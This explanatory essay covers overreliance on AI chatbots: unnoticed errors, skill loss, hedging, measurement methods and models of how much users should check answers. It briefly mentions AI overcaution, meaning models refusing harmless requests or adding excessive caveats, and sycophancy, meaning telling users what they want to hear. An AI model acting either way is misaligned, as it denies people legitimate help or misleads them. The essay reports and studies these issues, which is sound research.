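# Overreliance on AI chatbots: unnoticed errors, skill loss, and the effects of hedging and declining to answer

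## What overreliance is and why it became a concern

People overrely on an AI chatbot when they accept its answers or delegate work to it more than its accuracy warrants. In a typical case from 2023, lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that did not exist. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, had made them up, and the lawyers had not noticed, though looking up any one of them would have exposed the problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses the incident to argue that even skilled professionals accept wrong output when it sounds plausible and they have little time to check.

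Researchers in this field distinguish reliance, which is acting on an AI's output, from trust, which is an attitude. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes trust as the expectation that a machine or person will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. People are more likely to rely on a tool they trust, but trust alone does not determine whether they do. Someone with a deadline may use an answer they half doubt, and someone who trusts a tool may not use it because it takes more effort than it saves. A survey in which users report less trust is therefore poor evidence that they rely less on AI.

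Overreliance is accepting or depending on AI output more than its accuracy warrants. Underreliance is rejecting correct AI output that would have improved the result. Both do harm, so it makes little sense simply to reduce reliance. A lawyer who ignores everything a chatbot produces avoids citing the cases it invents, but also misses the real ones it finds.

A hedge is wording that marks a chatbot's answer as uncertain, such as "I'm not sure, but". Abstention is declining to answer because the model lacks the information or its confidence is too low. A policy refusal is declining because a rule forbids the request, whether or not the model could answer correctly. Users may see an apology and no answer in both cases, but only an abstention gives them any information about the model's accuracy.

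### Three claims in the GPT-4 system card

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and what it has done about them. Section 2.13 of the *GPT-4 System Card* covers overreliance in about a page. It contains three claims that are easy to confuse, but they involve different mechanisms, and some have better evidence than others.

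In its GPT-4 system card, OpenAI called overreliance "a failure mode that likely increases with model capability and reach". It reasoned that ordinary users find a better model's mistakes harder to spot and also trust the model more, so they question and check its answers less. OpenAI also said that users come to trust a model when it answers truthfully on subjects they know something about, and may then carry that trust over to subjects where they could not spot a mistake. It added that GPT-4's errors were more convincing than those of earlier models, partly because of an authoritative tone and partly because they appeared among accurate details.

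On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at not adding information that was missing from a text it was given. The error rate, the share of answers that are wrong before anyone checks them, was falling. OpenAI expected the catch rate, the share of wrong answers that users notice and don't use, to fall as well. Whether more errors then go unnoticed depends on which rate falls faster, and section 2.13 has no figure for the catch rate. OpenAI cited *Overreliance on AI* by Passi and Vorvoreanu, a Microsoft review of about 60 papers, for the idea that users verify less. The review appeared in June 2022, months before ChatGPT, so OpenAI was extending findings about older systems to a new one.

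Some later evidence on the "reach" half of the claim comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who had three language models label 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They counted an entry as overreliance only when all three models agreed. Between 2015 and 2025, the number of overreliance incidents rose as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of the total. This is consistent with more use bringing more cases. It cannot show that each user checks less, because the database includes only reported incidents and covers all kinds of AI.

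OpenAI claims in a single unsourced sentence that people who get used to the system and come to depend on it may fail to learn new skills or may lose important ones they already have. The first harm, impaired learning, affects a student who never acquires an ability because the AI did the work that would have taught it, while the second, skill loss, affects an experienced worker whose ability declines through disuse. Either could also add to the problem described in the capability claim, because a person who cannot do the task will have trouble noticing when the chatbot gets it wrong. Measuring the size of these effects requires studies of how people perform without the tool.

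GPT-4 still tended to hedge, and OpenAI wrote that some of its "early studies" suggested this could foster overreliance, as users come to trust the model's cautious approach. Users probably assume that a chatbot that sometimes admits doubt will do so whenever it has reason to, and that an answer without a hedge must therefore be safe. But OpenAI noted in the same paragraph that the model does not reliably admit its limitations, so an unhedged answer may still be wrong. OpenAI also worried that users might pay less attention to hedges and refusals over time.

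OpenAI gave no data for this claim. Section 2.13 does not describe the early studies or give the number of participants, the task or the size of the effect. On the same page, OpenAI also listed "hedging language within the model" among its existing defences against overreliance. The two statements can both be true. Hedges help people find errors when they appear mostly on wrong answers, but hedges scattered over right and wrong answers alike do not, and may still make the model seem careful. The difference is calibration, which is how closely stated or perceived confidence matches how often answers are right. Later experiments on wording have not settled the question either. Microsoft (2024), in a summary of research on reliance, reported that first-person expressions of uncertainty help reduce overreliance, but warned that measures of this sort can backfire and increase it.

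To reduce overreliance, OpenAI made GPT-4 stricter in rejecting requests that broke its content policy and more open to requests it could safely fulfil, partly to discourage users from disregarding refusals. These policy refusals do not prevent wrong answers to permitted questions, such as a lawyer's request for case law. OpenAI did distinguish between kinds of refusal when training GPT-4, using a rubric with separate categories for messages that cited a safety setting, said the model lacked the capability, or said it did not know the answer.

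### The same problem in control rooms and cockpits

Two of the three claims are much older than chatbots. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator monitored it, ready to take over if something went wrong. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, saw that this arrangement weakens the abilities it depends on. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially fine judgements of timing, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may in effect be a beginner again. Operators also lose quick recall of knowledge they rarely use. These losses matter because operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is difficult for a beginner. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on skills operators had gained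 by running them by hand, which the next generation could not be expected to have. The paper thus already distinguished skill loss in experienced operators from impaired learning in new ones.

Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may therefore need the largest investment in operator training. Bainbridge also advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, whereas a chatbot's invented court case is easy to miss in a fluent paragraph.

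In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite failures in how people use automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect, commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Hedges can produce false alarms in the same way. Suppose 5 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong, and it hedges on 4 of those but also on 19 of the 95 right ones. Then 19 of its 23 hedges are on correct answers. A user who checks every hedged answer will find nothing wrong about five times out of six, and may well stop checking. OpenAI's worry that users will learn to ignore hedges therefore seems plausible, even without the early studies.

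*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two ways people rely too much on automation. Complacency here means a lapse in monitoring, and it appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Automation bias appears when a decision aid is imperfect and people miss what it misses or follow it when it is wrong. Both affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. The review covered automation and decision aids of the period, so its findings may not fully apply to chatbots, but they give reason to doubt one of OpenAI's suggestions in the GPT-4 card, that developers should tell users how important it is to evaluate outputs critically.

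The claim about hedging has less early research behind it. Lee and See mention experiments in which software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users, and software that said "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive ones. Cautious wording can therefore make software appeal more to some people for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, but this doesn't show that they rely on it more.

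### What is different about a chatbot

Operators in these older studies typically faced an alarm, a reading or a recommendation, which they could accept or reject. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's answer rarely comes in that form. It is usually a passage of text that may be only partly right. A user can accept the general direction of an answer but doubt one of its facts, or keep two sentences and drop the third. The lawyers' brief might have contained sound legal argument alongside the six invented cases, and accepting that argument would not have been a mistake. Saying that a person "relied on the answer" is therefore too imprecise, because they may have relied on only part of it.

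A conversation also has no single point at which the user decides whether to accept the chatbot's suggestions. The user asks, reads, rephrases and asks again, and an early suggestion may shape later questions without the user explicitly accepting it. By the end, it can be hard to tell whether the result was the user's idea or the chatbot's.

Chatbots also have no fixed task. An autopilot flies an aircraft, and its pilots can learn where it fails. People use the same chatbot for tax questions, computer code and trouble with a partner, and research cited by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that they are poor at using its success in one area to predict how well it will do in another. For some uses no agreed right answer exists, so it is unclear what relying on a chatbot "more than its accuracy warrants" would mean. The range of uses also matters for skill loss. Few people mind that calculators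 have slowed their mental arithmetic, because calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. Writing, judgement and critical reasoning are broader skills, and people need them to notice a chatbot's errors.

### What later system cards test

System cards have grown a great deal since 2023, and they now also use "reliance" in another sense. In the 2025 *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI stressed advances in reducing hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which bear on the error rate. In October 2025, OpenAI published an addendum with a new test for "emotional reliance", which checks whether a model's output breaks the company's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The following month, in the card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI described this test as part of its baseline safety evaluations. Emotional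 reliance is a real concern but separate from overreliance on a chatbot's answers, because a person can become attached to a chatbot without accepting its answers unchecked, and vice versa.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "reliance" in the same sense, with emotional reliance as one of six categories in its tests for users under 18. OpenAI also counts it as progress that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats. Fewer caveats should help if people tune out warnings that come too often, though many of these caveats concern sensitive topics rather than accuracy. Anthropic included user wellbeing in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found that the model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive subjects.

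These evaluations grade how the model responds, so none of them tests any of the three claims from 2023. Testing those claims requires giving people wrong answers and recording whether they notice, or taking the chatbot away and seeing what they can still do.

OpenAI has not necessarily changed its mind. One of its employees, Lama Ahmad, co-authored the paper by Ibrahim and colleagues, which restates the claims about capability and skills in stronger terms than the GPT-4 card did. On hedging, the paper leans the other way from the card. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models which convey their uncertainty accurately could help users decide when to rely on them. They also acknowledge that empirical evidence of overreliance on language models is generally lacking and that the known harms are often isolated cases, which they attribute to the absence of good ways to measure overreliance.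 That may well be right, but evidence would also be scarce if the problem were small.

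## Measuring whether people rely too much

To measure overreliance, a researcher has to know what people would have answered without the AI. If someone gives the same wrong answer as a chatbot, the chatbot may have misled them, or they may have believed it already. To separate these cases, the standard procedure has participants answer a question alone, see the AI's answer, and then give a final answer. The researcher knows beforehand whether the AI is right, often because they planted the mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the design to older studies of human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that scored reliance against the correctness of the advice, and 20 of them used this kind of sequence.

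The procedure yields two rates:

- The overreliance rate is the number of times a person switches from a right answer to a wrong one, divided by the number of times they were right at first and the AI was wrong.
- The underreliance rate is the number of times a person keeps a wrong answer, divided by the number of times they were wrong at first and the AI was right.

Both rates leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that these cases can't show whether the person relied on the advice, because they had already chosen that answer.

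### An example with 100 questions

Suppose the AI is right on 70 of 100 questions and a person working alone is right on 50. Those 50 include 35 of the questions the AI gets right and 15 of the 30 it gets wrong.

| First answer | AI's answer | Questions | What the person does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 35 | Keeps the answer | 35 |
| Wrong | Right | 35 | Switches on 28, ignores the advice on 7 | 28 |
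| Right | Wrong | 15 | Keeps the answer on 9, switches on 6 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | Stays wrong | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | | 72 |

The overreliance rate is 6 out of 15, or 40%. The underreliance rate is 7 out of 35, or 20%. The final score of 72 is well above the person's own 50 but only two points better than copying the AI every time. Perfect judgement about when to switch would have given 85, since the person and the AI are both wrong on only 15 questions. The person lost 6 of the missing 13 points by following bad advice and the other 7 by ignoring good advice. A warning label that eliminated overreliance but doubled the underreliance rate would lower the score to 71.

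How often a person agrees with the AI measures neither rate. Suppose that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. The person's final answer then matches the AI's on 84 questions, but 50 of those answers already matched before the person saw any advice. Counting only the questions the AI got wrong has the same problem. The person ends up agreeing with 21 of the 30 wrong answers, or 70%. This is far above the overreliance rate of 40% because the person had already given 15 of those answers unaided.

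*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids counting those matches by defining a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the human one. Here that is 34 out of 50, or 68%. This is a sound measure of how much someone relies on the AI, but it doesn't show whether they do so at the right times. A second person could also switch 34 times, but on all 15 questions where the AI is wrong and only 19 of the 35 where it is right. Their agreement would still be 84 and their reliance level 68%, but they would score 54.

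In the example, the person avoids 9 of the AI's 30 wrong answers, a catch rate of 30%. The other 21 are escaped errors. Someone responsible for the quality of the finished work needs to count all 21, because a lawyer's mistake, for example, matters to the client even if the lawyer would have made it without the AI. The overreliance rate covers only the 6 errors that the person would have avoided alone, so it is the measure to use when deciding whether the chatbot is misleading people.

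The overreliance rate this procedure produces depends on few cases. With 6 switches out of 15, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 20% to over 60%, so researchers have to pool many people's answers. A more accurate AI leaves even fewer cases. If it gets 98 of 100 questions right, overreliance can show up on at most two questions, so researchers almost have to plant errors. Many people use a chatbot to avoid thinking about a question, but asking for a first answer makes them think about it before they see the AI's reply. The measured rate may therefore be lower than the rate in ordinary use.

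For numerical estimates, researchers often use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure divided by the gap between that figure and their first guess. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the AI's figure of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. This too measures only how much they relied on the AI, so the researcher still has to check whether 150 was closer to the truth than 100.

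### Shaw and Nave's experiments

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what happens when people can choose whether to consult a chatbot. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants in total and used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In these puzzles, a wrong answer comes to mind easily. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

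Shaw and Nave embedded GPT-4o in the survey and gave it hidden instructions. For each puzzle, the chatbot gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification. In the first experiment, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 could not. Those with access opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8%. The third experiment, with 450 people recruited online, tested whether pay and feedback would help. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right.

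| | Right without the chatbot | Right when its advice was right | Right when its advice was wrong | Wrong advice rejected after opening the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 20.2% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 42.3% |

In the first experiment, correct advice raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 14 (Shaw and Nave's abstract gives 15). People with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly when it happened to give them more wrong answers.

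Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 79.8% is not an overreliance rate, because the study did not record people's own answers before they saw the chatbot's. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to give anyway, and the group without a chatbot got more than half of its answers wrong. Some of the people counted as following bad advice had probably made the same mistake themselves.

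We can still estimate a rough overreliance rate from the group averages. People opened the chatbot on about 53% of the puzzles with wrong advice. If it affected their answers only when they opened it, the 14-point loss overall was a loss of about 27 points on those puzzles. If people would otherwise have got about 46% of them right, like the group without a chatbot, wrong advice made them lose roughly 60% of their right answers. That is lower than 80% but still a large effect. The rate would be higher if people opened the chatbot mainly when they were stuck, because they would have got fewer of those puzzles right without it.

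Pay and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected bad advice, from 20.0% to 42.3%, and people also followed good advice slightly more often. Much of the improvement may have come from people working harder on the puzzles rather than getting better at resisting the chatbot, because the same treatment raised accuracy without the chatbot from 42.4% to 64.2%. With or without pay and feedback, wrong advice left accuracy a little more than a quarter below what people managed alone. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and ordinary users rarely learn within seconds that an answer was wrong.

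The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who used the chatbot at least twice under this limit got 71.3% right with good advice and 12.1% with bad advice. On the one puzzle everyone did without the chatbot, people with the time limit got 32.6% right. A chatbot can therefore greatly raise or lower a hurried user's accuracy. Across the experiments, people who reported more trust in AI were more affected by whether its advice was right, and people who did better on a short intelligence test were less affected. Trust surveys are therefore somewhat useful for predicting who will overrely on AI, but they can't measure how often it happens.

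### Whether puzzles and planted errors carry over to ordinary use

Shaw and Nave acknowledge that their results come from a controlled setting, a single type of reasoning and brief exposure to the chatbot. Their puzzles resemble ordinary questions in that people chose whether to ask the chatbot and could read a fluent justification. But a mistake that matches the user's intuition is unusually hard to notice. Intuition doesn't make an invented court case seem either right or wrong, and anyone can look the case up.

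The error rate is also unrealistic, because a current chatbot would seldom miss puzzles like these, and a product that was wrong half the time would soon lose its users. It isn't obvious whether the experiments understate or overstate overreliance. People who keep seeing mistakes may become suspicious, so the experiments may understate overreliance on a chatbot that is usually right. But the participants had little at stake, and people may well take more care over a tax return, in which case the experiments overstate it. The wider literature has similar limits. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 simulated the AI.

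Perhaps the most important difference is that ordinary users can look things up. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) let 199 people use any source while answering six factual questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and each participant saw three wrong answers. A browser extension recorded the web addresses they visited, so the researchers didn't have to rely on participants' memories of what they had checked.

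Participants still relied too much on chatbots. Some checked every answer and others never checked, and their existing opinion of chatbots explained this difference better than anything about the answers. Participants agreed more with a warm chatbot's wrong answers than with a neutral one's. Consulting another AI predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web search did not. However, the questions were obscure, and participants earned £0.10 for each question they answered, so they had little reason to spend minutes searching.

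The experiment also shows that it can be hard to establish which answers are right. One question asked which country has the most forest per person. The answer was Suriname while the experiment ran, but Guyana by the end of November. Anyone who reuses a set of planted errors therefore has to check that each one is still wrong.

Together, these experiments show that wrong answers from a chatbot can lead people away from right ones, even when people can check the answers. The experiments are also a good way to compare two versions of a chatbot under the same conditions. But their percentages are not estimates of how often people rely too much on chatbots at work or at home.

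### Errors in longer pieces of work

Scoring single answers is of limited use when people ask a chatbot for an essay or a plan, because they may keep only part of it. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the text people keep, either by counting the edits between the chatbot's draft and the finished version or by comparing their meaning sentence by sentence. These methods don't measure whether people should have kept the text. For tasks with no agreed right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking at outcomes instead, and counting it as overreliance when someone relies on the chatbot and doesn't get the desired result. But a plan can fail through bad luck even when its author checked everything sensibly.

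Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in longer tasks and looked for signs of overreliance in how people worked. Their 77 participants, recruited from two universities, used a chatbot for three tasks. In one, they ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, and also did a ranking without the chatbot for comparison. In another, they summarised a 700-word scientific article with 11 planted errors, one of which changed the purpose of sneezing from flushing out particulates to flushing out cells. In the third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen, for which the researchers had prepared 20 false details. For the summary and the trip, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the finished work.

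The researchers recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting, cut the records into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, and used a clustering program to group similar stretches. They then compared the groups with the overreliance scores and described five patterns:

- In trip planning, people with high scores typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low scores did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
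- In the summary and the trip, people with low scores began by reading the task carefully.
- In the ranking task, people with high scores went back to the chatbot for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Those with low scores read its answer and then did the ranking on their own.
- In the summary, people with high scores scrolled roughly to prominent places and pasted long passages, while those with low scores went to specific spots and made small changes.
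- In the ranking task, some people with high scores paused for a long time before asking the chatbot, then accepted what it told them.

These signs are useful because a product could look for them without knowing whether its own answers are right. But part of the link exists because anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes its errors. Copying would therefore go with high scores even if it revealed nothing about how carefully people had read. The score can also make people look more careful than they were. The chatbot gave the false travel details only when someone asked about the relevant subject, so a person who asked little could finish with few errors without having caught any. Pasting a correct paragraph unchanged is also just efficient. A company could reasonably use these patterns to decide where to look more closely, but not to conclude that a particular user relies too much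 on the chatbot.

### What conversation records contain

Records of real conversations avoid artificial settings and planted errors. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. They came from two public collections, one of conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and one of ChatGPT conversations from people who had agreed to take part. In 368,644 exchanges, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classified these replies as checking (asking "Are you sure?", for example), challenging (saying the answer is wrong or offering a correction) or accepting (simply carrying on).

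Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies, and this behaviour was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned about 70% of the answers or more. Sceptical conversations were more common in technical help than in writing. This fits the split that Yazan and colleagues saw between people who always check and people who never do, although these figures compare conversations rather than people, and the same user may be more careful with code than with letters.

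Biswas and Lin also found that phrases appealing to research, experts or reports appeared in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address appeared in only 1.33%. After allowing for errors in their phrase detector, they estimate that appeals to authority outnumbered links by roughly 10 or 20 to one. The records may also lack links that users saw on screen. Even so, the answers often referred to evidence without giving users an easy way to look at it.

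When an answer contained a hedge, the odds that the user would check it rather than accept it were only 10% higher, and the odds of a challenge were only 4% higher. In technical help, hedges went with slightly more checking but fewer challenges. Refusals were associated with about twice the odds of a challenge. None of this proves cause and effect, since a chatbot may hedge most on the questions that users would have queried anyway. The hedge detector was also crude, agreeing with a human reviewer on only 72% of a sample of about 20, and its errors would tend to hide a real effect.

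Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were right, so 28.7% is not a catch rate and the remaining 71.3% is not a measure of overreliance. Users should carry on after a right answer. Someone labelled as accepting an answer may have looked it up in another window, and someone labelled as checking may only have asked the same chatbot to confirm its own claim. The analysis also leaves out every answer that got no reply, so it misses what may be the most important case, in which a person asks one question, copies the answer into a report and closes the window.

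The labels are also uncertain. One human reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels, and 81% of the accepting labels. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the program missed.

### Why surveys and logs disagree

People report more checking than the conversation records suggest. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. The survey included an open question about whether people checked AI results, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, while 24% said they checked rarely or never.

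Later surveys give very different figures for people who always check. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified some of the time, 39 people said never and 14 (about 1.4%) said always. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% said they always verified factual content. The wording probably accounts for much of the gap. The question in the second survey was "What kinds of outputs do you always verify?", which implies that people always verify something and prompts them to pick from a list.

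The surveys also count people, whereas the conversation records count exchanges. If every user checked one answer in ten, all of them could truthfully say that they check sometimes, but a perfect log would show checking on 10% of answers. Heavy users also contribute far more exchanges to a log than occasional users do, while a survey counts each person once. An estimate that 75% of people check and an estimate that users question 28.7% of answers can therefore both be right.

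Chat logs miss a common form of checking. In the Google and Ad Council survey, a quarter of the people who answered the relevant question said they compared answers with other sources, typically through a search engine or a website, and chat transcripts don't record this. Surveys probably overstate how often people check, because people know that checking is the responsible answer and may remember the times they did it better than the times they didn't.

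People may also say they check answers when they check very little. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% said that they checked when a result looked suspicious, seemed absurd or contradicted what they knew. One respondent wrote, "I always check if I'm not sure." Kelley and colleagues warn that these people may not check an answer if they can't spot any of its errors. Even a conscientious user can't look up everything. *WildClaims* (2025) identified 121,905 factual claims in 7,587 ChatGPT replies, many of them in conversations about creative writing or editing. That is about 16 claims per reply, so someone could look up just one and still honestly report having checked the answer. By the paper's conservative estimate, between 18% and 51% of conversations contain claims that need verifying.

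A company can estimate its own catch rate by having experts grade a sample of real answers, with users' permission, and then checking what users did with the wrong ones. Planting false medical advice in a live product would be irresponsible. The share of wrong answers that users visibly corrected would be a minimum for the catch rate, since some users will have found the mistake elsewhere and said nothing. A browser extension like the one Yazan and colleagues used, installed by volunteers, would show how often users looked for information outside the chat. The company could then run the two-answer procedure on the same kinds of question with a separate group of volunteers to find out how many of the errors that users missed would have been avoided without the chatbot. It would tell these volunteers afterwards which answers were false.

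## Working out how much checking a better model will get

Checking a chatbot's answer takes time, which is wasted if the answer has no errors. As the chatbot improves, a user who checks as carefully as before finds fewer errors for the same effort, so it is reasonable to check less. How much less depends on how long errors take to find and how much damage they do if missed.

### How long a sensible user checks

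Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works this out with a formula from search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out for the US Navy in the 1940s. A user receives a draft that contains an error with probability q and spends V minutes checking it. If there is an error, the chance of finding it in that time is

1 − exp(−V/k)

where k is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error. In Lijo's example k is 5, so five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86% and fifteen finds 95%. An error that the user finds costs R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs c minutes later, to the user or to someone else. Lijo sets R at 10 and c at 600, which means that an escaped error takes ten hours to put right.

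The user wants to spend as few minutes as possible in total, counting the checking, the repairs and the later damage. Finding an error saves c − R, or 590 minutes. If 10% of drafts contain an error, each minute spent at the start of a check saves 11.8 minutes on average. Later minutes save less, because they help only if the earlier ones missed the error. The user should stop when another minute of checking would save only one minute:

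(q/k) × (c − R) × exp(−V/k) = 1

Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V = k ln(q/q∗), where q∗ = k/(c − R)

ln is the natural logarithm, and q∗ is the error rate below which checking is not worth starting. In the example, q∗ is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

| Error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Share of errors missed | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
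| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 42% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 100% | 5 |

As the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the share of errors that the user misses rises from 8% to 85%. The number of missed errors per 1,000 drafts doesn't change, because errors become rarer in the same proportion as the user becomes more likely to miss them. So until the error rate falls below q∗, a better chatbot makes the work faster but no more accurate.

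A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove overreliance. A user who catches only 15% of a chatbot's errors may be checking the right amount. At an error rate of 1%, a user who never checks loses only about four seconds per draft compared with one who checks the best amount.

While the error rate is above q∗, fewer errors will escape only if errors become quicker to find or the user has more reason to look for them. Halving k to 2.5 minutes halves the number that escape. More errors escape if they become harder to find, for example because the user's skill has declined.

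The result also depends on who loses the time when an error escapes. Suppose the user loses only 60 of the 600 minutes and a client or colleague loses the rest. The user's own q∗ is then 5/50, or 10%. If the chatbot is wrong one time in ten, this user has no personal reason to check, and 100 errors per 1,000 drafts get through instead of 8.5. Even a user who judges the chatbot's accuracy perfectly may therefore rely on it far more than is good for everyone else.

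### When users misjudge the chatbot

Users rarely know a chatbot's error rate. If the rate is 10% but users believe it is 1%, they check each draft for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes. They save about 12 minutes per draft, including time they would have spent on repairs, but 8.5% of their drafts go out with an error, ten times as many as before. After counting the damage from those errors, they lose a net 33.5 minutes per draft. In general, a user who believes the error rate is m times lower than it is, but still does some checking, loses k(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft.

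The opposite mistake wastes much less time. Someone who thinks the chatbot is ten times worse than it is loses 7 minutes per draft, mostly through unnecessary checking. Overrating a good chatbot also wastes less time than overrating a poor one. If the true error rate is 2% and the user believes it is 0.2%, they stop checking altogether and lose about 2.5 minutes per draft.

In Lijo's model, a better chatbot leads to worse work only if the user's trust grows faster than the chatbot's accuracy. For example, a user who knows that the error rate is 10% lets 0.85% of drafts through with an error. If an upgrade halves the error rate to 5% and the user decides checking is no longer necessary, 5% of drafts get through with an error, almost six times as many. OpenAI's capability claim requires something like this if better models are to make outcomes worse as well as reduce checking.

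Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion using a different model, in which a worker divides a fixed number of hours among projects. Each project takes some time to set up, then the AI attempts it and the worker reviews the result. More review makes each project likelier to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. A worker who judges the AI correctly always gets at least as much done with a better AI, but one who overrates it badly enough can get less done, possibly even less than with no AI.

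Suppose, for example, that setting up a project takes an hour, and that an hour of the worker's own effort fixes a failed attempt 63% of the time. Working alone for a 40-hour week, the worker does best by spending about 1.15 hours on each project after setup, which yields 12.7 successful projects. If an AI succeeds on 21% of projects and the worker knows this, they can shorten their reviews and complete 14.3. But if the worker thinks the AI succeeds half the time, the best plan seems to be to skip review and start 40 projects. Because the AI's actual success rate is still 21%, only about 8 of those succeed.

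In this example, the damage comes from trusting the AI while it is still weak. Once the worker has stopped reviewing, each improvement in the AI raises output again, and the worker is better off than with no AI once the AI succeeds about a third of the time. However, Qi and Wang assume that a failed project is worth nothing but does no harm. If an undetected failure takes ten hours to fix, as in Lijo's example, skipping review is still a mistake with a much more accurate AI.

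Qi and Wang also give reasons why experience may not correct a user's beliefs: accuracy varies between tasks, new versions appear within months, and people often find out whether advice was right only when they follow it. Users can also underrate an AI. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research on diagnostic automation, which found that people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists who gave an AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. On average they performed about as well with the AI as without it, although the AI alone did better than roughly three-quarters of them. Qi and Wang find that workers who underrate an AI still gain from improvements, but more slowly.

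### How many clean answers justify stopping

A user should stop checking only once the error rate is below q∗, which the user has to establish from experience. Lijo uses the standard statistical rule that if an auditor checks n drafts thoroughly and finds no errors, the true error rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below q∗ therefore takes about 3/q∗ audited drafts with no errors. In the example that is 352 drafts, because a chatbot with an error rate of 0.85% would have a 5% chance of producing 352 drafts in a row without an error.

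An audit long enough to find 99% of errors takes about 23 minutes at k = 5, so 352 audits take about 135 hours. A company with thousands of similar drafts can spend that long, but an individual user probably can't. Twenty good answers in a row might convince many people, but the error rate could still be nearly 14%. The count also applies only to one kind of task, so good answers about recipes don't justify skipping the check on a tax question.

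### What the model assumes

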